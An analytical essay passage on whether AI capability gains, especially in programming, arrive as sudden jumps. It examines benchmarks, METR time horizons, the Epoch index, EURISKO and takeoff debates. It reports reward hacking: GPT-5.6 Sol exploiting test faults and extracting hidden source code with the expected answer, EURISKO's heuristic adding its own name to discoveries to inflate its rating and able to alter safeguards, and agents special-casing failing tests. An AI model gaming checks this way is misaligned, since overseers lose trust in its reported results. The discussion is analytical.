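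The benchmark's more lenient score, the share of tasks with at least 95% of tests passed, also exaggerates changes near its threshold. If tests were independent, a program with a 94% chance of passing each of 770 tests would reach the threshold about 12% of the time, while one with a 96% chance would reach it about 92% of the time. Real tests fail in groups, which weakens the effect, but part of the rise from six near solutions to 141 could still come from many programs improving slightly and crossing the threshold. Average pass rates for the same runs would show how much.

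### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar effect as language models get bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply, which could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores.

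Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. If an answer has five digits and earns credit only when all five are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the curves became much smoother. With a larger set of questions, even small models scored above zero. They found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

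Wei replied in a blog post that year that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. This is a strong point for programs, since one wrong comparison can make a function useless. The sudden rise is then a real change in usefulness, even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that a finer measure could have prevented some surprises, but not that every ability improves smoothly.

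Later work suggests that some jumps don't depend on how answers are scored. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On several tests, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss, so the threshold seems to depend on how well a model has learned rather than on its size.

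Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that training small models further on a task makes the ability to do it appear earlier. They used this to predict whether models with up to four times as much training computation would have that ability. An ability that seems to emerge abruptly on ordinary tests can therefore be partly predictable.

This dispute is about how scores change with model size, and a jump in scores as models grow can still be gradual over time. If a score jumps when training computation grows tenfold, and developers increase computation fourfold a year, the jump takes about 20 months. It looks instantaneous only if nobody releases a model of intermediate size.

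### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids some of these problems by using tasks of very different lengths. Its measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

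P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of two-hour tasks, two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run by itself.

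These results also expose a weakness in the 100-step calculation. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it would have roughly even odds on each of these tasks and would succeed in all six attempts on about one in 64. Its success evidently also depends on what a task requires.

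Horizons have grown exponentially, which looks sudden on an ordinary chart because a doubling from 8 hours to 16 adds as many hours as all the progress before it. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same space, the growth is close to a straight line.

The slope of that line is less certain. METR (2026) released a revised version in January with more tasks and new software for running them. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the measurements had changed. The estimate since 2024 was 89 days. In March METR corrected another mistake that had affected its results. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the horizons to October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models appeared.

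AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is almost impossible to reach at these speeds. Even at METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 145,000. A model would have to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. Reporting the size of a jump in AI in months or years makes more sense than asking whether it passes that threshold.

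By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, so the measure could no longer show a jump or a slowdown among the best models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

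In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

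Everyday work is also harder than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* offers some support, estimating that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks might have been expected to do better. Researchers may also have given agents different work as the agents improved, making the two figures less comparable.

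### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so that it can continue when individual ones become too easy. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Two models who never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. On the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which fixes the scale.

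According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This is a steeper trend rather than a jump, because a jump would lift scores above the old trend by a fixed amount, while a steeper trend produces a gap that starts at zero and keeps growing. The two can be hard to tell apart soon after a change.

Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump in performance and faster improvement. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well on individual measures, so progress may have sped up gradually instead of jumping in late 2024.

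AI Impacts' formula gives a rough size for the initial step. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record was 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 136.6 that September. At 8 points a year, a gain of 6.6 would take about ten months. It took less than three, so the jump was about seven months of extra progress. The best scores in the table had been rising by only 3 points a year since GPT-4, and at that rate the jump was about two years. It could be smaller, since o1-mini's score is uncertain, between 133 and 138. OpenAI's o1 added another 6 points in December, after which the record followed the faster trend.

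The strongest alternative candidate for a jump is the earlier release of GPT-4, in March 2023. The Decoder calls it an outlier at launch, and it led the index for about a year, whereas later leaders typically held the top spot for seven weeks. But Epoch AI advises caution about its estimates from before 2023, so it is harder to judge how far GPT-4 departed from the earlier trend.

The index isn't specific to programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra the highest general score, 166, but a software score of 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics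 and programming tasks whose answers software can check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

### A step at Mythos or a steeper slope?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

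Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same. He already doubted this, and he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue along a steeper line. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three such models between July and October.

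The steeper line is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the full case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

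Even if progress inside a company is smooth, the public sees it only when the company releases a model. If a company trains three models in succession and releases only the last, outsiders see one large gain where its staff saw three smaller ones.

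## What does the history imply about future jumps?

The scores on record show at most one modest jump, but some researchers expect a far larger one, because they think AI systems will become able to improve themselves. Applied to programming, their argument has four premises:

1. Autonomous programming requires general program understanding, which works on unfamiliar programs as well as familiar ones.
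2. Such understanding arrives all at once, not piece by piece.
3. A system that has it can improve its own code.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, so progress feeds on itself.

If all four are true, AI could quickly go from helping programmers to far surpassing them, and past scores would give little warning.

The first premise is too strong. Coding agents still misjudge much of the code they work on, yet they wrote a C compiler and ported Bun to another language, because they could check their results against an existing program. The premise is more plausible for software that has no such program to check against, such as the shopkeeper's booking page.

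The second premise doesn't fit the record so far, because the abilities involved in understanding programs have arrived separately and unevenly. Models learned to predict the outputs of short functions and then to find bugs in short programs, but agents in large projects still rarely notice their own earlier mistakes. However, the record covers only partial understanding, so it doesn't rule out a missing ingredient that would suddenly connect these abilities.

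### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried out the third and fourth premises decades before language models existed. His 1976 program AM searched for interesting ideas in mathematics, starting from basic concepts about finite sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas to explore and how to vary them.

AM stored each concept as a short LISP program that tests whether something is an example of it. In Python, the test for a set whose members are all sets would look like this:

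```
def set_of_sets(x):
    return is_set(x) and all(is_set(y) for y in x)
```

To generalise the concept, AM could replace `is_set` with `is_list`. It treated the new program as the definition of a concept too, then looked for examples of that concept and for patterns among them. AM got from sets to arithmetic this way. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes AM as essentially an automatic programming system, because all it did was modify small programs.

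He also explains why that worked. LISP is closely tied to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are very short LISP programs, and a small edit to one often produces another. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit seldom produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), add that AM couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, so it was still using rules suited to sets when it began working on numbers.

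The obvious remedy was to let the heuristics work on one another. Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 to try this, and for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, either of which could be more than a page of code, so nearly every edit broke the heuristic. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into many small parts with labelled purposes, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. After that, edits often produced heuristics that made sense.

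EURISKO became famous for winning a war game. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Most players entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO simulated battles, drew rules from the results, and settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won, and after the organisers changed the rules, EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

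Lenat gives himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, because he reviewed EURISKO's heuristics about every 12 hours of running and deleted the bad ones. He also says the program found loopholes in the game's rules, not principles of naval design.

EURISKO's attempts to improve its own code went much worse. It found that one LISP test for equality, EQ, was a stricter version of another, EQUAL, and could be faster. It replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own program. A few of these changes helped, but most introduced bugs, because the two tests don't always agree. Every change it made to the code that controlled its search caused a bug. Lenat blames EURISKO's inadequate grasp of programming. He had observed that a large program is so finely balanced that a random change will probably break it.

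EURISKO also found a shortcut that resembles the reward hacking of today's models. Lenat was puzzled when one new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Since the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, Lenat had to put some of the code where they couldn't reach it.

EURISKO did improve itself, but slowly. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, none of which was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers. This result is weaker evidence about the third premise than it seems, because EURISKO lacked the program understanding that the premise assumes. It does show that access to its own code is not enough for a system to improve itself quickly.

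The evidence is also thin. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) stated that there was no known reproduction of EURISKO's results. Lenat built both programs and helped one of them win, so his explanation is not independent.

### Two lessons from one failure

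The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about EURISKO in 2008 as part of a wider dispute about sudden AI progress. The institute published the dispute in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky was impressed that EURISKO could revise even the rules it used to revise rules, which neither people nor natural selection can do to themselves in the same way. He argued that it still stalled, with each improvement leading to too few further ones, because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search.

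He illustrated the problem with an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, applied to itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. It can then do 20% more optimising in the same time, which raises the gain to 24%. The next pass raises it to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, the total is

first gain × (1 + k + k² + …) = first gain / (1 − k)

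as long as k is below 1. Here k is 0.2. With k at 0.9 the total would be ten times the first gain, and at 1 or more it would grow until something else stopped it.

According to a summary of his December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted from this that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or improve explosively when applied to itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely, because k would have to stay within a narrow range.

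Hanson preferred the lesson Lenat himself had drawn, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. This view led Lenat to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson argued that if knowledge matters more than clever design, a new design is less likely to produce a sudden jump, because knowledge takes time to accumulate. He also pointed out that people have long used tools to build better tools, and that this has very rarely changed the overall rate of growth.

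Language models are slight evidence against both positions. Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary human writing, and Yudkowsky doubted it. Yudkowsky was right about that, since models learned from ordinary text and code, and a general training method did what Lenat's staff had tried to do by hand. But the models needed an enormous amount of that text, which supports Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. They also improved over several years under the control of large teams, as he would have expected.

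The history of program synthesis mostly fits Hanson's picture of many partial methods that each add a little. Merging equivalent expressions, learning from counterexamples and dividing a problem into cases each made search more practical without making it general. But not all the contributions were small, since AlphaCode's performance came far more from its language model than from the older search methods around it.

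### Do weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to expect gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will use it because it is already valuable. He therefore predicted that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so the faster growth would be a clear warning.

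Yudkowsky answered that earlier, weaker versions nearly always exist, but denied that they have proportionate effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go even though it used mostly familiar techniques. Chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the equipment of a human brain, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

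The nuclear pile follows the same formula as the compiler. Each neutron sets off k others on average. With k at 0.9, one neutron leads to about ten in total before the reaction dies out, and with k at 0.99 it leads to about 100. With k just above 1, the reaction grows by itself. A small, steady change in the pile produces a very large change in its output. But the same calculation weakens the claim that a threshold would surprise everyone, because anyone counting neutrons could watch the total climb from ten to 100 and predict what came next.

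Christiano replies to the comparison with chimpanzees that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness across many fields, so it may have skipped intermediate designs that human engineers, who want usefulness, would find and sell. Yudkowsky considers this a poor excuse for setting aside the only case we have. He thinks the human brain shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities together, whatever the design process selects for. He conceded that training a network by many small adjustments fits Christiano's account somewhat better than evolution did, since it produces broad but shallow abilities early.

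Programming has followed Christiano's path so far. Codex usually failed on its first attempt at a problem, but it was still useful because a programmer could discard the failures. Revenue from much better models was growing fast by early 2026, long before any of them could replace a software team on every kind of project. Yudkowsky had expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker systems from having much economic effect. That expectation held up better for medicine than for code, which a company can use without outside approval. He noted that designing a vaccine was already quick, while getting it approved was slow.

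Autonomous programming may still have a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes. An agent that makes one serious mistake in 20 changes is a great help to a programmer who reviews its work, but a shopkeeper who can't read code can't use it safely. If the error rate keeps falling steadily, at some point the shopkeeper will be able to use the agent without a programmer. Use of such agents could then jump even though their ability had improved only gradually. That would greatly affect programmers' jobs, but it wouldn't require a sudden gain in understanding.

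### Forecasts that failed

Optimistic predictions about automatic programming have a poor record. In 1969 Waldinger and Lee claimed that their system's programs needed no debugging, but a decade later the deductive method still produced only programs of a few lines. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, yet "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". In both cases, people assumed that a method that worked on small examples would also work on larger ones.

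Pessimists have also been wrong since about 2020. In 1986 Fred Brooks expected little from automatic programming outside a few narrow fields, and expectations were still low when AlphaCode appeared in 2022. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared people who complained about AlphaCode's mistakes to someone who meets a talking dog and criticises its grammar. He found the system astounding compared with the AI of his student days, 20 to 25 years earlier.

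Aaronson also passed on a colleague's more specific doubt, that the number of programs AlphaCode had to generate for each problem, already a million, might grow roughly exponentially with the length of the program needed. If so, slightly longer programs would require impossibly many attempts. The reasoning was sound for a system that writes each program in one go and can't repair it. Agents, such as those that wrote the C compiler, avoided this limit by testing their work as they went. Hüttel's argument from complexity theory has a similar weakness, because it concerns the hardest cases, not the programs people usually want.

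One of Aaronson's expectations has held up. He agreed with a reader that working out what a customer wants would be harder for AI than solving contest problems. The evidence for autonomous programming is still weakest where the AI has to work out what the customer wants.

Both the optimists and the pessimists judged the future by the methods of their time. The optimists expected hand-built systems to work beyond the small problems they suited, and the pessimists assumed that the limits of hand-built systems, or of the first language models, were limits on machines in general. Their errors don't show that programming by machine is always further off than it looks, or that every remaining obstacle will soon be overcome.

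### What hand-built systems can tell us about trained ones

Six decades of hand-built methods are weak evidence about how fast trained networks will improve. Wills's plan recogniser improved only when a person added plans to its library, and KIDS needed people to encode each family of algorithms. That work was slow and had to start again in each new field. A trained network improves when developers add data, computing power or better training methods, and one round of training can raise its performance in many fields at once, which has no parallel in the earlier record.

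Some difficulties, such as incomplete specifications, belong to the task itself and have appeared under every method, from the first theorem provers to today's agents. EURISKO's heuristic found its shortcut for the same reason that an agent can special-case a failing test, which is that the measure could be satisfied without doing the intended work. A better learner doesn't automatically remove that problem, and may find more ways to exploit the measure.

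The third premise also means something different for a language model than it did for EURISKO. EURISKO consisted of readable rules, so it could in principle improve itself by editing them. A language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers learned in training. No programmer can read those numbers as a program, and expertise in ordinary code wouldn't by itself show how to change them. A model can more easily improve the software that trains and runs its successors, but testing a new training method takes computing power and time as well as good code.

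This slows the self-improvement loop but doesn't stop it. A system that wrote better training software, chose better experiments and invented better training methods would improve its successor even if it never edited its own weights. Yudkowsky similarly warned against treating any one of his scenarios as essential to his case. People could also make a discovery that causes a jump without any self-improvement, so refuting the argument's third premise wouldn't rule one out.

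### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research, so people could begin to look for the feedback that the fourth premise describes. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, including Anthropic's count of the code Claude wrote and OpenAI's estimate of the number of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own.

Neither figure measures how much faster research was going. The limit that Brooks's argument puts on faster coding applies to research too. If people still do a share s of the work at their old speed, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s:

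| Share of the work left to people | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

The same limit gives some support to the view that a jump is coming. If AI takes over the work at a steady rate, most of the speed-up comes at the end, when it takes over the last few tasks. Cutting the share of work done by people from 50% to 40% raises the maximum speed-up from 2 times to 2.5 times, while cutting it from 11% to 1% raises the maximum from about 9 times to 100 times. Before then, however, waiting for experiments to finish would probably become the main limit.

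Measuring pace is therefore more useful than measuring share. Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads, but says the pace of that research has not doubled in a sustained way. METR's assessment, which relied on Anthropic's data, found that the company's models had been improving faster since October 2025. But feedback may not be the cause, since Anthropic's growing revenue also let it afford far more computing power and staff.

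In terms of the compiler example, the question is whether k has reached 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, meaning AI's contribution to AI research would fade without continued work and spending by people. Naam, who thinks METR's chart overstates AI's ability to do research, also doubts that an explosion is imminent.

This evidence counts against the claim that the fourth premise is already true. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement would either stall or explode, since AI has made a real but limited contribution to its own development for several years. He could answer that people still direct the work, so AI is not yet fully improving itself. That is a fair reply, but it means the prediction can't be tested until people stop directing the work.

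### Observations that would favour each side

Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute is equally likely on either view. Both sides expect weaker systems to come before a strong one, and both expect steep curves for a while, so observing these things doesn't help decide between the views. A company's announcement that AI writes 95% of its code instead of 80% would be little evidence for either view without a measure of how fast its research was going.

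A jump would look more likely if one new system gained a year or more of progress on many unrelated measures, including handling unclear requests and maintaining its own code, without a matching increase in computing power. Signs that k was rising would matter even more. To look for them, researchers could give successive models the same computing power and time, ask each to improve the training of a small model with no human help, and see whether the improved methods led to still larger improvements in the next round. EURISKO would have failed this test because its gains dwindled. Gains that grew from one generation to the next would directly support the fourth premise.

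Gradual change would look more likely if each new share of research that AI took over brought a smaller gain than the last, because experiments and computing power had become the bottleneck. Christiano's case would also be stronger if rival companies stayed within a few months of one another, since a company whose improvements compounded should pull ahead. If the world economy grew much faster than its usual 3% a year before any AI system could run a software company alone, that would fit his forecast better than Yudkowsky's.

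Outsiders might not see these signs in time. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of any commercial product. If so, only someone with access to a company's unreleased models and development records could tell whether progress there had begun to speed up further progress.
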